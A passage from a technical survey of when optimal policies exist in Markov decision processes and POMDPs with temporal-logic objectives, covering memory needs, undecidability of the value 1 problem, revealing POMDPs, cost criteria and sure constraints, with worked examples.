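The last constraint simplifies to x₀ ≥ x₁, so the smallest solution is x₀ = x₁ = 0.9. The agent attains this value by taking the detour whenever it is in s0. The probability of k failed detours in a row is 0.4^k, so the agent reaches s1 with probability 1, after 1.67 attempts on average.

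Giving up on the detour early lowers the probability of success. An agent that takes the direct route after one failed detour succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. If it waits for three failures, the probability is 0.8936.

### Memory and running time

The agent's memory has to hold the state of the automaton. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis cite a construction that turns a formula of length n into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(n) states. A construction that Shmuel Safra published in 1988 turns a Büchi automaton with m states into a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2^O(m log m) states. Together they give a doubly exponential bound, 2^(2^O(n)), on the number of memory values, so storing one value takes only exponentially many bits. Many formulas need far fewer values. The automaton for the formula in the example has three states.

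Kiefer and colleagues note that in finite MDPs, deterministic memoryless policies are enough for parity and Rabin objectives but not for Streett objectives. A Streett objective is a list of requirements that must all hold, each of the form "if the run visits K_i infinitely often, it also visits L_i infinitely often".

For example, a robot in a corridor between an office and a coffee room may have to visit both rooms infinitely often. A deterministic memoryless policy always sends it through the same door. The robot can instead alternate between the doors, which takes one bit of memory, or choose by tossing a fair coin each time, which takes no memory and visits both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. The tree in the proof leads to one target state, so it works for a Rabin pair but not for two separate targets. A deterministic Rabin automaton for the robot's task has to record which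 room comes next, so it provides the bit of memory needed to alternate.

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give an algorithm that tests whether a program satisfies its formula with probability 1 under every scheduler. It runs in time quadratic in the size of the program and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They also prove that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. If the process has no nondeterministic choices, the test takes time linear in the size of the program and singly exponential in the length of the formula. They remark that programs tend to be large and specifications short, so the dependence on program size matters more in practice.

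Their algorithm uses Büchi automata that are "deterministic in the limit", meaning that all moves are deterministic once the automaton has visited an accepting state. Such an automaton needs 2^O(m) states, instead of the 2^O(m log m) needed for full determinism. It is enough for deciding whether some policy satisfies a formula with positive probability, because the test requires only a positive chance that the earlier moves turn out right.

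The exact maximum is harder to get, because a premature move can lower the probability of success, as in the coin example. Voloshin and colleagues also use automata of this kind and treat the nondeterministic moves, or "jumps", as extra actions for the agent. This gives the exact maximum if the agent can postpone a jump without loss until it reaches a part of the process where it can win.

The value itself can be computed by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the product. *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications* (2017) studies both the qualitative problem, where the probability threshold is 0, and the quantitative problem, where it is higher, for fragments of LTL. All these algorithms need the transition probabilities as input. An optimal policy exists whether or not the agent knows these probabilities, but finding one by trial is a separate problem.

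### Taking the memory away

The theorem allows policies with memory because some formulas need it. One example is X r ∧ F ¬r, which requires the robot to wait in its room and then leave. No memoryless policy attains the value for this formula, but a policy with one bit of memory does.

The product process shows why. It has two copies of the room, one for the first step and one for all later steps. If the robot stays with probability a in the first copy and b in the second, it succeeds with probability a when b is below 1 and 0 when b = 1. Choosing a = 1 and b = 0 is therefore optimal.

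A memoryless policy on the original process has to use the same probability in both copies, so a = b = p and the policy cannot achieve the optimum.

Suppose instead that the robot must be in the room after one step and outside after two, which is X r ∧ XX ¬r. A memoryless policy now succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. So a best memoryless policy exists, but a policy with one bit of memory again succeeds with probability 1.

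A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is always a best one among them. A policy with memory may still satisfy the formula with much higher probability.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Whether an agent can satisfy a formula with probability 1 in a finite MDP depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. The question therefore also makes sense when the probabilities are only partly known. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, study processes in which an adversarial environment chooses the transition probabilities from given sets.

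They assume finitely many states and actions. Each state–action pair has its own compact set of possible distributions, and the environment picks one after seeing the agent's action. It may choose differently each time, and its choice for one pair does not restrict its choices for others. The value is the supremum, over the agent's policies, of the lowest satisfaction probability that the environment can force.

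For parity objectives in finite processes, almost-sure and limit-sure satisfaction coincide, meaning that if the agent can guarantee probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, it can guarantee probability 1. A single deterministic memoryless policy does so from every state of value 1. For an LTL formula, this policy is defined on the product of the process and a parity automaton, so it uses finite memory on the original process.

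The proof relies on the lemma that if a memoryless policy guarantees a probability of at least m > 0 of satisfying the objective from every state, against every environment, then it guarantees probability 1. At every point of a run, the chance of satisfying the objective is still at least m, but by Lévy's zero–one law that chance tends to 0 along almost every run that fails. So the failing runs have probability 0.

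For reachability, the algorithm of Asadi and colleagues removes states until the lemma applies. In each round, it finds the states from which the environment can ensure that the agent never reaches the target, then removes them and all states from which the environment can force a positive chance of entering them. In their example, the agent moves along a chain from s1 to s4. At each of the first three states, its move leads either to the next state or to the target s5, and the environment can set each probability anywhere between about 0.36 and 0.64. The state s4 is a trap. The algorithm removes s3 and s4 in the first round, s2 in the second and s1 in the third. From s1, the environment can hold the probability of reaching s5 down to 1 − 0.64³, or about 0.74.

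This method requires compactness. Suppose an action reaches the target with a probability that the environment chooses from (0, 1/2], and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Every attempt has a positive chance of success, so the algorithm would keep the state. But the environment can choose ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on for successive attempts, which keeps the total chance of success below any given ε. The set is not compact because it lacks its limit point 0. If the set is compact and every choice gives a positive chance, that chance has a positive minimum, so repeated attempts succeed with probability 1.

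The algorithms also need an efficient way to check which transitions the agent or the environment can force. Asadi and colleagues give one for several common kinds of uncertainty set. With it, the number of checks the reachability algorithm needs grows with the cube of the number of states. The basic parity algorithm is polynomial if the number of priorities is fixed.

Their theorem covers only the value 1, so it does not show whether an agent can attain a value such as 0.74. If each uncertainty set is a polytope, the environment needs to choose only among the polytope's finitely many corners. The process then becomes a finite stochastic game, which can be exponentially larger than the original process. The 2004 theorem applies to that game and gives the agent an optimal deterministic memoryless policy for any parity objective, whatever the value.

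## From 2003: hidden states can leave the best probability out of reach

The existence theorem for finite processes assumes that the agent can see the current state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden. After each action the agent receives one of finitely many signals, which may depend on the action and on the states before and after it. A policy chooses the next action based on the history of actions and signals. If only one signal is possible, the agent learns nothing from it, and the process is called blind. Even a blind process with four states and two actions can have no optimal policy.

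### Beliefs

The agent's belief is the probability distribution over hidden states that follows from its history. Write P(s, a, s′, z) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with signal z. If the agent has belief b, takes action a and receives z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = Σ_s b(s) P(s, a, s′, z) / Σ_s Σ_t b(s) P(s, a, t, z).

The denominator is the probability of receiving z.

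In the tiger problem, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman published in 1994, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent has to open the other. The agent can first listen as often as it likes. Suppose the two doors are equally likely at the start, and each time the agent listens, it hears a noise from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side otherwise. After one noise on the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. This probability rises to 0.970 after two noises on the left and 0.995 after three. It keeps rising with each further noise on the left but never reaches 1, because every sequence of noises is possible wherever the tiger is. The agent can therefore have infinitely many different beliefs, even though the tiger has only two possible positions.

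The agent always knows its own belief, so it faces a fully observed process whose states are beliefs. That process is usually infinite, and the proof for finite processes then fails because it needs a fixed minimum loss for every action that loses value. In the tiger problem, opening the likelier door loses 0.15 after one noise, 0.030 after two and 0.005 after three, so there is no minimum. An agent that listens until one side is far enough ahead can survive with probability as close to 1 as it likes, but no policy survives with probability exactly 1.

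### Wait or commit

A blind example from *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) corresponds exactly to the stopping example. The process starts in s0, and the agent can wait or commit. The paper leaves the transition probabilities open, and here they are 1/2.

| Hidden state | Wait | Commit |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | stay with probability 1/2, move to s1 with probability 1/2 | permanent failure |
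| s1 | stay | target |

An agent that saw the state would wait for s1, commit, and succeed with probability 1. A blind agent knows only how many times it has waited. After n waits, its belief assigns probability 2^(−n) to s0 and 1 − 2^(−n) to s1, so committing succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n). These are the same probabilities as in the stopping example, with beliefs in place of stages, so again no policy attains the value of 1.

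If the agent waits forever, the hidden state eventually becomes s1 with probability 1, so "always wait" is an optimal policy for the formula F s1. However, the agent never knows that it has arrived in s1, and it must act on that knowledge to reach the target.

In a POMDP, a memoryless policy looks only at the current signal. Here that leaves a single number, the probability p of committing at each step. If p > 0, the agent eventually commits, so it succeeds from s1 with probability 1. Its success probability x from s0 satisfies

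x = (1 − p)(x/2 + 1/2), so x = (1 − p)/(1 + p).

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.98, and it approaches 1 as p approaches 0. But at p = 0 the agent never commits and x is 0. To keep the risk of failure at 1 per cent, the memoryless agent has to wait 198 times on average, while an agent that can count needs only 7 waits.

### Rank policies

The limit of these improving policies never commits, so it cannot show that the value is 1. Asadi and colleagues describe the whole sequence instead. A rank policy assigns a rank, a whole number r(a) ≥ 0, to each action a that it uses. For each ε > 0, the agent takes action a with probability proportional to ε^r(a). As ε shrinks, actions of rank 0 stay common and actions of higher rank become rarer.

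In wait-or-commit, let "wait" have rank 0 and "commit" rank 1. The agent commits with probability ε/(1 + ε) at each step and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 2ε), which tends to 1 as ε tends to 0. If both actions have rank 0, the agent chooses each with probability 1/2 at each step and succeeds with probability 1/3.

Some processes need more than two ranks. Suppose that a new action, "prepare", leads from s1 to a further state s2, and that the agent can reach the target only by committing in s2. The run fails if the agent prepares in s0 or commits in s0 or s1. The agent must usually wait before it prepares and prepare before it commits, so "wait", "prepare" and "commit" must have ranks 0, 1 and 2. With ε = 0.01, the agent succeeds with probability 0.97. If "prepare" and "commit" both have rank 1, about half of the runs fail in s1 however small ε is.

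Asadi and colleagues prove that if memoryless policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1, then some rank policy can too, with ranks short enough to write down in polynomial space. This is because only the relative speeds at which the action probabilities vanish affect the limit. Those speeds must satisfy a system of linear inequalities, and if such a system is solvable, it has a solution in whole numbers of moderate length.

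An algorithm can check a rank policy in polynomial time. It groups states into classes that the agent explores fully before leaving when ε is small, and works out where the agent goes when it leaves each class. In wait-or-commit, the agent leaves s1 only by committing, which is rare at any one step but always leads to the target. The check succeeds if the target is the only reachable class that the agent never leaves.

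Deciding whether memoryless policies are limit-sure is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. It is also NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Asadi and colleagues show this by turning a logical formula into a POMDP. The process picks one of the formula's m clauses at random and visits its variables in turn. The agent sees a signal that identifies the variable, but not the clause or whether the variable is negated, so it has to give each variable the same truth value in every clause. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the agent can succeed with probability 1. Otherwise, it succeeds with probability at most 1 − 1/m.

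The result extends to any fixed number of memory values and to parity objectives, and so to LTL through the product construction. If no policy with ten memory values works, one with eleven still might. No algorithm can compute in advance how many values would be enough, because checking policies with that many would answer the general question, which is undecidable.

### What an algorithm can decide

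A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. For reachability in POMDPs, Asadi and colleagues collect the following results:

| Question | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Does some policy succeed with probability 1? | decidable, EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Is the value 1? | undecidable | NP-complete |
| Does some policy succeed with probability at least λ? | undecidable | ETR-complete |

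EXPTIME-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

The threshold question in the last row is the oldest of the three. Fijalkow (2014), in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?*, credits its undecidability to Azaria Paz's 1971 textbook. Chatterjee (2009), in *Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*, derives results of this kind from Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm solves in general. Each tile in a given set has one string on top and another below, and the problem is to decide whether tiles can be laid in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and the bottom spell the same string.

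The proof works because a belief can store a string of any length as a single number. For example, the probability x that a hidden bit equals 1 can store a string of the digits 1 and 2. When the agent appends a digit a, the process keeps the bit with probability 1/3, sets it to 1 with probability a/3 and sets it to 0 otherwise, so the new probability is (x + a)/3. Starting from 0, different strings always give different numbers. The string 12 gives 1/3 and then 7/9, and the string 21 gives 2/3 and then 5/9.

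In a simplified version of the construction, each action lays a tile. Hidden bits store the top string as x and the bottom string as y. Once the agent has laid at least one tile it can stop, and it then faces two independent lotteries, which it wins with probabilities 1/2 + (x − y)/2 and 1/2 − (x − y)/2. It reaches the target if it wins both, which has probability

1/4 − (x − y)²/4.

So some policy reaches the target with probability at least 1/4 exactly when the tiles have a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether any policy meets a given probability threshold would therefore solve Post's problem.

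*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can even approximate the value of every POMDP to within a given error.

Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010) proved in *Probabilistic Automata on Finite words* that no algorithm can decide whether a value is exactly 1, which had been an open question. Their proof concerns probabilistic automata, blind processes in which the agent picks a finite sequence of actions and succeeds if the process ends in an accepting state. Chatterjee and Henzinger published the corresponding results for infinite runs the same year.

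The problem remains undecidable even when every transition probability is 0, 1/2 or 1, according to *Two Recursively Inseparable Problems for Probabilistic Automata* (2017). Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011) proved in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* that it is undecidable even with only one random transition. In that case, however, Gimbert and Oualhadj can decide whether some sequence succeeds with probability greater than a given λ.

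For safety objectives, an optimal policy always exists when the agent has finitely many actions. As in fully observed processes, the agent maximises the probability of staying safe if it always takes an action that preserves the expected value, and every belief has such an action. Chatterjee shows that an algorithm can decide whether a blind agent can stay safe with probability 1, but that threshold questions for safety, such as whether the best policy succeeds with probability greater than one half, are undecidable.

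These difficulties persist when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) find that limit-sure safety is then EXPTIME-complete and limit-sure reachability is undecidable.

### What undecidability means for the agent

For reachability, an algorithm can decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1. If none does, either the value is below 1, or it is 1 but no policy attains it. No algorithm can always distinguish these two cases, because combining it with the first algorithm would decide whether the value is 1, which is undecidable. The second case never occurs in a finite process with visible states.

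An agent can still search for good policies by going through all finite plans one by one, computing each plan's success probability and keeping the best so far. The best probability found rises towards the value, because any policy achieves almost all of its success probability within some finite number of steps. If the value is 1, the search eventually finds a plan that succeeds with probability at least 0.99. If the value is 0.98, a search for such a plan never ends, and in general the agent cannot tell that it should stop. It may know that its current plan succeeds with probability 0.97 but not whether a much better one exists.

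Fijalkow reports that the value 1 problem is complete for the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable problems and has the halting problem at its first level. Therefore, no general proof search can confirm every correct "yes" answer or every correct "no" answer.

Partial methods can settle many cases. The Markov monoid algorithm of Fijalkow and colleagues ignores the exact probabilities and tracks which transitions remain possible in the limit. It combines action sequences by performing one after another and by repeating one so often that transitions whose probability tends to zero drop out. In wait-or-commit, repeating "wait" removes the chance of still being in s0, and a "commit" after that leads only to the target, so the algorithm finds that the value is 1.

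A positive answer is always correct, but *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (2015) notes that a negative one is not guaranteed to be correct in general. For leaktight automata, both answers are correct, and an algorithm can test whether an automaton is leaktight. Fijalkow reports that this class strictly contains all the other classes for which the problem was then known to be decidable.

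### Processes that sometimes reveal their state

In the tiger problem and in wait-or-commit, the agent never becomes certain of the state. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which the agent repeatedly becomes certain. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent can with probability 1 deduce the state infinitely often. It is strongly revealing if every possible transition can produce a signal that identifies the new state. The strong condition implies the weak one and is easy to check one transition at a time, but checking the weak condition is EXPTIME-complete.

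The algorithm replaces each belief by its support, the set of states that have positive probability. A process with n states has at most 2^n − 1 supports, so this gives a finite MDP. In strongly revealing processes, some policy satisfies a parity objective with probability 1 exactly when some policy does so in this MDP, where each support is assigned the highest number of any of its states. Deciding whether such a policy exists is then EXPTIME-complete. Without revelations, it is undecidable even for co-Büchi objectives.

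Weak revelations are enough for the algorithm if the parity objective uses only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, which covers Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. With 1, 2 and 3, the problem is undecidable again. Belly and colleagues explain the difference with an example that repeats a version of the wait-or-commit choice forever. In each round, waiting can send the agent back to the start of the round, and the agent receives a signal when this happens. After n waits without a return, committing leads to a bad state with probability 2^(−n) and otherwise to a good one. Then a new round begins. The objective is to visit the good state infinitely often and the bad state only finitely often.

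An agent that commits in round n after n uninterrupted waits visits the bad state at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time on average, so it satisfies the objective with probability 1. The single-round game has no optimal policy, but the repeated game has one because the objective allows finitely many visits to the bad state. The policy needs unlimited memory because it has to count ever longer waits. An agent with finite memory faces at least some fixed positive risk in every round, so it fails with probability 1. To prove undecidability, Belly and colleagues replace the waiting phase with an arbitrary probabilistic automaton. The agent can then win with probability 1 exactly when the automaton has value 1.

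Their results concern success with probability 1. For lower values, *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that every strongly revealing process has an optimal policy for every parity objective. Limit-sure and almost-sure success therefore coincide, as they do when states are visible. An algorithm can also approximate the value to within any given error in exponential time.

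The proof first reduces the parity objective to reaching, and knowing that one has reached, a state from which the agent can win with probability 1. It then follows the same lines as the Dubins–Savage test. An action is reliable if it preserves the expected value, and every belief has at least one reliable action. Suppose the agent picks uniformly among the reliable actions. With n states, k actions and smallest positive transition probability δ, it learns within n + 2 steps, with probability at least

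q = δ²(δ/k)^n,

that it is in a winning state or in one from which it can no longer win. This bound holds from every belief, so with probability 1 the agent eventually learns one or the other. Since the expected value has not changed along the way, it wins with probability equal to the value.

In the original wait-or-commit process, "wait" is the only reliable action, and it never reaches the target. Now suppose that each wait also reveals the new state with probability 0.01, and that the agent always sees whether it has succeeded or failed. The agent can then succeed with probability 1 by waiting until it learns that it is in s1 and then committing, which takes 101 waits on average. An agent that accepts a 1 per cent risk of failure can commit after 7 waits.

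For this example, the general bound behind the exponential-time algorithm allows about 3 × 10^16 steps to come within 0.01 of the value, although 460 waits and a commit are enough.

Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelations are common in practice, for example in systems that occasionally reset in a visible way, but leave the question to future work. They tested their algorithm on a version of the tiger problem in which listening sometimes reveals the tiger's position for certain. Three standard deep reinforcement-learning methods, each trained for 10,000 steps, did not match the algorithm's performance. The training was short and the reward scheme simple, so the comparison is weak evidence of what learning could achieve with longer training or a better reward scheme.

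Their method also gives information about processes that reveal nothing. One can add a small chance of revelation to every transition of any POMDP and run the algorithm on the result. If no policy succeeds with probability 1 in the modified POMDP, none does in the original, because an agent can ignore the extra signals. The converse is false, since wait-or-commit has a policy that succeeds with probability 1 when the signals are added but has no optimal policy without them.

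## From 2011: secondary costs and constraints that must never fail

A finite process with a visible state always has a policy that maximises the probability of an LTL formula, and usually has many. The formula GF g, for example, requires infinitely many visits to g but leaves open how often the agent goes there and what it does in between. Engineers therefore add a second criterion. In *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014), Ding and Smith, with Calin Belta and Daniela Rus, look for the policy with the lowest running cost among those that maximise the probability of the formula. The article extends two conference papers that the four published in 2011. Voloshin and colleagues pose a similar problem for an agent that must learn the transition probabilities.

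Unlike the highest probability, the lowest cost may be out of reach, even in a process with two states.

### Visiting as rarely as possible

In state x the agent can stay or move to g, and either action costs 1. From g it returns to x at a cost of 3. The formula is GF g, and its value is 1. A memoryless agent attains this value by moving to g with any fixed probability η > 0 whenever it is in x.

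Each step from x costs 1 and each step from g costs 3, so the long-run average cost is 1 + 2f, where f is the fraction of time the agent spends in g. After each visit to g, the agent spends 1/η steps in x on average. So f = η/(1 + η), and the average cost is

(1 + 3η)/(1 + η).

| η | Average steps between visits to g | Average cost | Probability of GF g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.18 | 1 |
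| 0.01 | 101 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0 | no visits | 1 | 0 |

For every η above 0, a smaller η gives a lower cost, so no memoryless policy has the lowest cost among those that satisfy the formula. In the stopping example, the limit of the improving policies has a much lower success probability than the policies that approach it. Here the cost changes smoothly and the limiting policy has cost 1, but that policy never visits g, so the agent may not choose it.

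The problem remains with any finite amount of memory. A finite-memory policy turns the process into a finite Markov chain, where any state visited infinitely often is visited a positive fraction of the time. So f is positive and the average cost is above 1.

With unlimited memory, the agent can visit g ever more rarely. Suppose that in round k it stays in x for k steps, moves to g and returns. The round takes k + 2 steps and costs k + 4. After n rounds, the average cost per step is

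1 + 2n / (n(n + 1)/2 + 2n) = 1 + 4/(n + 5),

which tends to 1. After 395 rounds, or 79,000 steps, it is 1.01. The agent visits g infinitely often on every run, so this policy attains both the highest probability and the lowest cost. Whether a cheapest policy exists therefore depends on whether the agent may keep an unbounded count.

### How the definitions deal with a missing minimum

Voloshin and colleagues define the best policy π* as one that minimises J + λg among the probability-optimal policies that are memoryless on the product process. J is the expected cost before the run settles into the states it visits forever, g is the expected long-run average cost after that, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on g. Both expectations cover only runs that satisfy the formula.

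Their illustration has the same structure as the rare-visit example. Inside an accepting end component, the agent can follow a loop of two steps that cost 4 each, or a loop of three steps that cost 7, 7 and 4. Only the longer loop passes through the accepting state. Always taking the short loop costs 4 per step but fails the formula. Choosing the loops with equal probability satisfies it. They give the cost of this policy as 5, the mean of the two loops' averages, but the cost per step is 26/5 = 5.2 because the agent spends more time in the longer loop.

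They then recommend taking the short loop almost always, with a small probability η of random actions, and describe the result as "arbitrarily close" to the lowest cost. A footnote adds that the optimal policy may not be deterministic, though it can be very nearly deterministic. But no memoryless policy is optimal in this illustration, because halving η always lowers the cost.

Their main theorem shows that, with high probability, their algorithm returns a policy whose satisfaction probability and cost are each within a separately chosen error of π*'s. The proof starts from the states that π* visits forever, so it assumes that π* exists. In the rare-visit example π* does not exist, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

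The repair is to compare the returned policy with the infimum of the costs instead. One of their lemmas supports this reading by showing that, for any error, a small enough η keeps the average cost within that error of the cost of the policy without random actions. In the rare-visit example, η = 0.005 is enough for an error of 0.01.

One corollary is harder to repair. It claims that, for large enough λ, the returned policy has exactly the lowest average cost of all probability-optimal policies. The threshold for λ is calculated by dividing by the smallest difference in average cost between the best policy and any policy with a different average. The rare-visit example has no best policy, and the gap between a policy's cost and the infimum, 2η/(1 + η), can be arbitrarily small.

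A smaller η also means longer waits between visits. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their task of walking between an office and a coffee room, where the returned policy may take exponentially long to complete one loop. The policy still satisfies the formula because the formula sets no deadline.

Ding and Smith avoid the incentive to delay by measuring cost per cycle. The formula must have the form GF p ∧ ψ, where ψ can be any LTL formula, and each visit to a p-state completes a cycle. If a robot gathers data and p marks the places where it uploads them, the objective is the expected cost between uploads. When p marks g in the rare-visit example, a cycle costs 3 + 1/η on average. The minimum is 4, at η = 1, so the agent should go to g at every opportunity.

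The formula ψ can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot must also inspect a machine infinitely often. A cycle without an inspection costs 1 and a cycle with one costs 4. If the robot inspects in one cycle out of every k, the average is 1 + 3/k, which again has no minimum. A robot that inspects only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on brings the average down to 1. Ding and Smith allow this policy, because they let the agent's choice depend on time, but their algorithm searches only among memoryless policies on the product.

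The algorithm improves a policy step by step and reports whether the final one is optimal. It reports "optimal" only if the policy keeps visiting accepting states and has the lowest cost per cycle, even among policies that violate ψ. In the inspection example, no memoryless policy meets both conditions, so the algorithm reports "not optimal".

Ding and Smith prove that, for some tasks, this cannot happen. One class of formulas requires the robot to visit several kinds of place, including p, in a fixed cyclic order. Completing infinitely many cycles satisfies the whole formula, so the robot has nothing extra to postpone. They also tested the algorithm on a robot that picks up items and must deliver each one before collecting the next. The product process had 37,269 states, and the algorithm found an optimal policy in 14 iterations. The whole case study took about 20 minutes on a laptop.

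### Constraints that must hold on every run

A formula can have probability 1 and still fail on a possible run. An agent that tosses a fair coin until it gets heads stops with probability 1, but it never stops on the run where every toss is tails, which is possible even though it has probability 0. A sure constraint must hold on every possible run, including those with probability 0. Whether it holds depends only on which transitions are possible, so errors in the estimated probabilities do not affect it.

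Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, study agents that must satisfy one formula surely and another with the highest possible probability. In a simple version of their retry example, an agent in state x can stay or try. Trying leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise back to x. An agent that reaches the goal remains there forever. The sure constraint is that the agent tries only finitely often.

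An agent that tries until it succeeds reaches the goal and satisfies the constraint with probability 1. But on the run where every try fails, it tries forever. This violates the constraint, which must hold on every run, so the agent has to give up after some number N of failures. It then succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−N). As in the stopping example, no permitted policy, randomised or not, attains the supremum of 1.

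This process is finite and the agent sees its state, but the theorem on finite processes does not apply, because it concerns the best policy among all policies and the constraint rules out the one that attains the value. If the constraint only had to hold with probability 1, trying until success would be optimal.

A finite penalty cannot replace the constraint either. Yamauchi and Tei point out that an agent that can retry forever may succeed almost surely, even though the run in which every attempt fails violates the constraint. That run has probability 0, so penalising it does not change the expected reward.

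They credit Shaull Almagor, Orna Kupferman and Yaron Velner (2016) with an earlier result of this kind, for MDPs in which the agent must satisfy a parity condition surely and minimise its expected average cost. An optimal policy may not exist there either. The retry example is such a case if each step costs 0 in the goal and 1 elsewhere. An agent that gives up after N failures has an expected long-run average cost of 2^(−N), which can approach 0 but not reach it. Unlike in the rare-visit example, unlimited memory does not help, because every permitted policy has some chance of ending outside the goal.

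### Attainment as a decision problem

An optimal policy exists for some processes and not for others. Yamauchi and Tei study the problem of deciding algorithmically whether one exists in a finite stochastic game. The agent chooses the move in some states, an opponent chooses it in others, and the move is random in the rest. Both players see the full history. The opponent's choices may depend on all of it, but the agent must use a deterministic finite-memory policy, which Yamauchi and Tei call a pure finite controller.

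The sure constraint and the objective are both Streett conditions. The value is the supremum, over controllers that surely satisfy the constraint, of the lowest probability of satisfying the objective that the opponent can force. Yamauchi and Tei distinguish three questions about this value.

| Question | Answer in the retry example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent guarantee a given probability q? | yes for q = 0.99, with 7 tries | coNP-complete |
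| Does some controller attain the value, when nobody supplies the value? | no | P^NP-complete |
| What is the value, as an exact fraction? | 1 | FP^NP-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. P^NP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can also query a solver for NP problems, where each query may depend on earlier answers. FP^NP is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is a number or a string. Unless NP = coNP, the second question is therefore strictly harder than the first.

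Answering "no" to the first question requires an upper bound that holds for every permitted controller. One can get such a bound by fixing a good policy for the opponent, which leaves an ordinary MDP, but this can change the answer. In the full retry example, a try leads to a state where the opponent chooses between tossing the coin and sending the agent straight to the goal. The value is 1 under either fixed choice, but a single try attains it if the opponent always sends the agent to the goal, while no controller attains it if the opponent always tosses the coin.

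Fixing the opponent's policy can also allow new controllers. For example, a controller that would retry forever is allowed against an opponent that always sends the agent to the goal, because the first try succeeds. Yamauchi and Tei prove that the opponent nevertheless has a policy, based only on the current state, that leaves three things unchanged: the states from which the agent can satisfy the constraint surely, the value of each of these states, and whether some controller attains that value. This policy and a table of upper bounds on the values together give a short proof of a "no" answer.

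Their criterion for attainment has two parts, much like the Dubins–Savage test. The first restricts both players to moves that preserve the value. The second is that, in this smaller game, a controller can satisfy the constraint surely and, with probability 1, either achieve the objective or end up in states of value 0. Some controller attains the value in the original game exactly when this is possible. In the retry example with the coin, staying and trying both preserve the value of 1, so the agent would have to reach the goal with probability 1, which it cannot do with a bounded number of tries.

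An algorithm for the second question first finds the value by answering the first question repeatedly with different thresholds. This search ends because the value is a fraction whose denominator is at most Q, the product of the denominators of the chance probabilities. The algorithm then checks whether the agent can guarantee the value itself.

One of their examples suggests why this extra work is hard to avoid. The opponent chooses between two branches. In one, the agent attains a value of 3/64. In the other, the agent faces a retry problem with an unattained supremum r, and the value of the whole game is the smaller of the two numbers:

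- If r = 5/128, the opponent chooses the retry branch. The value is 5/128, and no controller attains it.
- If r = 7/128, the value is 3/64, and the agent attains it by retrying often enough on the other branch. If each try has an even chance of working, three tries guarantee 7/8 × 7/128 = 49/1024, which is just above 3/64.

The answer depends on which of two numbers is greater, and a larger game can encode long computations that produce both numbers.

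Attainment in these games is decidable, unlike the value 1 problem for POMDPs, although deciding it may take very long in the worst case. When the conditions are parity conditions and at least one of them uses a fixed number of priorities, the first two questions are each in both NP and coNP.

These results come from a preprint. Yamauchi and Tei state that they used an AI tool, Codex, to help develop the proofs, that they checked the manuscript by hand, and that no proof assistant has certified it.

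### What finite controllers cost

A controller that attains the value may need many memory values, or modes. Suppose the opponent chooses between a safe outcome worth 0.99 to the agent and a retry problem in which each try succeeds with probability 0.1. To attain the value, which is 0.99, the agent must keep trying until the probability that all tries fail is at most 0.01, which takes 44 tries. The controller needs a separate mode for each try, since returning to an earlier mode would let it try forever.

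More generally, if a try succeeds with probability 1/Q and the safe outcome is worth 1 − 1/R, the number of modes grows in proportion to Q log R. Yamauchi and Tei prove that Q log R, times a factor that depends only on the number of states, is an upper bound for all games. They leave open how large that factor has to be.

Requiring a finite controller can also change the value. Yamauchi and Tei cite a 2017 result by Raphaël Berthon, Mickael Randour and Jean-François Raskin, who found an MDP in which every finite-memory policy that surely satisfies the constraint achieves the objective with probability 0, while an infinite-memory policy achieves it with probability 1.

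A game played in rounds shows how this can happen. In each round the agent may toss a fair coin as often as it likes, and the round ends when the coin lands heads or the agent pays a forfeit. The agent must complete infinitely many rounds on every possible run, and it wants to pay only finitely often. As in the repeated wait-or-commit game, an agent that allows itself n tosses in round n pays at most once on average, so with probability 1 it pays only finitely often. A controller with M modes can toss at most M times in a round, because otherwise endless tails would keep it in that round forever. It therefore pays with probability at least 2^(−M) in every round, so with probability 1 it pays infinitely often.

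The complexity results do not cover agents with infinite memory. Yamauchi and Tei also leave randomised finite controllers aside.

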